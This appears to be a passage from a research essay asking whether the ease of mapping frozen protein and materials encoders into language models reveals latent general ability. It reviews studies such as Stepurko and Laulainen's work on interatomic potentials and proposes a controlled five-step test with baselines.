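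Some useful grouping doesn't require training. In *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) took vectors for about 155,000 crystals from two frozen potentials, Orb-v3 and UMA-S. They trained predictors on these vectors for nine properties, five of which were not in the potentials' training objectives. They compared the results with predictions from chemical composition alone and from the same networks with random weights.

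The table shows the share of variance explained for three of the five new properties. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can conduct, and the bulk modulus is resistance to compression. The last column shows the gain from training compared with random weights.

| Property | Composition only | Orb-v3 | UMA-S | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.27–0.30 |
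| Bulk modulus | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Magnetic-moment density | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.03–0.06 |

The band gap result is good evidence that training on energies and forces also gave the potentials some information about electrons, which is a case of near transfer. The bulk modulus score is higher, but most of it comes from the input and the design of the network. Someone who tested only the trained potentials might wrongly conclude that training had added more information about bulk modulus than about band gap.

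The more freedom the map has, the less its success reveals about the encoder. Shi and colleagues point out that a trained linear connector can undo any invertible linear change to an encoder's vectors, so its success shows only that the needed information is available in linear form.

As in the DNA study, the receiver can answer questions about diseases from its own knowledge, but it may also ignore a good vector. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three pairs of language models were measurably aligned and that matching states could be retrieved well above chance, but inserted states affected the generated text in only one pair.

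None of these requirements involves ability outside the encoder's domain. Telling proteins apart and grouping them is within a protein model's domain, and freedom is a property of the map. Answers about diseases or drugs are outside the encoder's domain, but the receiver supplies them. An easy map therefore doesn't require far transfer, and it requires near transfer only if the test depends on distinctions the encoder didn't learn in training.

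### The missing comparison

If an easy map indicates latent general ability, specialised models that map more easily should do better outside their domains. No published study appears to have tested this, either across models or across checkpoints of a single model.

The closest studies that compare many models are of language models. Ruthardt and colleagues found that language models with higher scores on a knowledge test also mapped better to an image encoder. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports a correlation of 0.73 between neighbour overlap with an image encoder and accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but states that alignment is not a universal proxy for capability. Language models are already general, and these tests measure what they can do with text, so we can infer little from these results about hidden abilities in a protein or materials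 model.

For specialised models, *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) examines how well one potential's features can reconstruct another's, which is close to measuring how easily one maps to the other. Stepurko and Laulainen come closest to the missing comparison because they also tested properties outside the training objective.

Ridge maps were fitted between the vectors of Orb-v3 and UMA-S on 32,000 crystals. A linear predictor trained on one potential's vectors was then applied to converted vectors from the other. When UMA-S vectors were converted to Orb-v3's space, scores for all nine properties were within 0.05 of those obtained with Orb-v3's own vectors. In the other direction, scores for eight of the nine were within 0.06.

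The map revealed shared information even though the potentials' neighbour overlap was only 0.248. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the overlap was measured on individual atoms with differences between chemical elements removed, while the maps used averages over whole crystals with those differences left in.

The map also transferred properties about equally well whether the potentials had learned a lot about them in training, as with the band gap, or very little, as with the bulk modulus. In this case, how easily a property mapped didn't show whether the information was learned or already available from an untrained network. The study compared only two models, too few to show whether easier mapping goes with greater ability.

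### A test that could decide the matter

A study of protein models could make the missing comparison in five steps:

1. Collect about 30 independently trained protein encoders. That number gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Checkpoints from one training run would also be useful, but they are too alike to count as separate models.
2. Measure each encoder's performance on ordinary protein tasks.
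3. Measure how easily it maps to several language models. Fit a rotation, a ridge map and a small nonlinear network, each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and record accuracy on held-out proteins.
4. Measure near and far transfer without a language model.
5. Check whether ease of mapping predicts transfer better than performance on ordinary protein tasks already does.

The researchers should hold out whole families of concepts. For example, they could leave out every protein that carries substances across cell membranes, along with every description of that function. If they leave out only individual proteins, the map can succeed by matching each one to a close relative in the training data.

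To test near transfer, the researchers could predict properties that no encoder was trained on. To test far transfer, they could freeze an encoder's inner layers and train only small new input and output layers on tasks unrelated to proteins. The gain over the same network with random weights would measure what protein training had contributed. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2021 study of transfer in the opposite direction, in which Lu and colleagues found that a pretrained language model's weights can generalise to tasks in other modalities.

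Each of these baselines removes a different explanation for an easy map:

| Baseline | What a good result with it would mean |
|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the encoder | The input and the network's design are enough |
| Hand-built features, such as amino-acid counts | Simple properties of the sequence are enough |
| Shuffled sequence | The order of the amino acids doesn't matter, or the prompt reveals the answer |
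| Description of the nearest known protein | Similarity to known proteins is enough |
| Random code for each protein | The map has memorised its training items |
| Receiver stitched to itself | The added layer improves results without the source |

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the last of these baselines for image models. Its stitched models beat self-stitched ones by 0.7% to 5.5% on classification tasks. This is better evidence that the source contributes something than a comparison with the unmodified receiver would be.

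Testing every encoder with every language model would help separate the encoder's contribution from the language model's. Suppose encoders A and B reach 40% and 30% with one language model, and 60% and 50% with another that has more information about proteins. Changing the language model adds 20 points, while choosing the better encoder adds 10, so only the 10-point difference is evidence about the encoders. The test should also include questions that the language models can't answer from a protein's name, such as questions about the measured effect of a new mutation.

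The tests of transfer need controls too. Stepurko and Laulainen found that UMA-S's full vectors predicted a crystal's symmetry class with a score of 0.90 out of 1. When they rotated the crystals at random, the score fell to 0.41. Their predictor had relied on how the database orients its crystals, which has nothing to do with symmetry. The score for an untrained copy of UMA-S also fell, from 0.85 to 0.32.

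The fifth step matters because better protein models may both map more easily and transfer better. Let M be ease of mapping, P performance on protein tasks and T transfer, and write r for the correlation between two of them. The correlation between M and T that remains after accounting for P is

(r(M, T) − r(M, P) · r(T, P)) / √((1 − r(M, P)²) · (1 − r(T, P)²))

If r(M, T) is 0.6, r(M, P) is 0.8 and r(T, P) is 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Ease of mapping would then seem to predict transfer, but it would not improve a prediction already based on an ordinary test of protein performance.

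If ease of mapping predicted only near transfer, it would be a useful guide to which protein model to reuse for new protein tasks. To support latent generality in the stronger sense, it would have to predict far transfer. The far-transfer test could also show no correlation because no protein model helps with unrelated tasks, which would leave no differences to predict. That result would still be informative, because it would show that encoders that map easily have no measurable far transfer.
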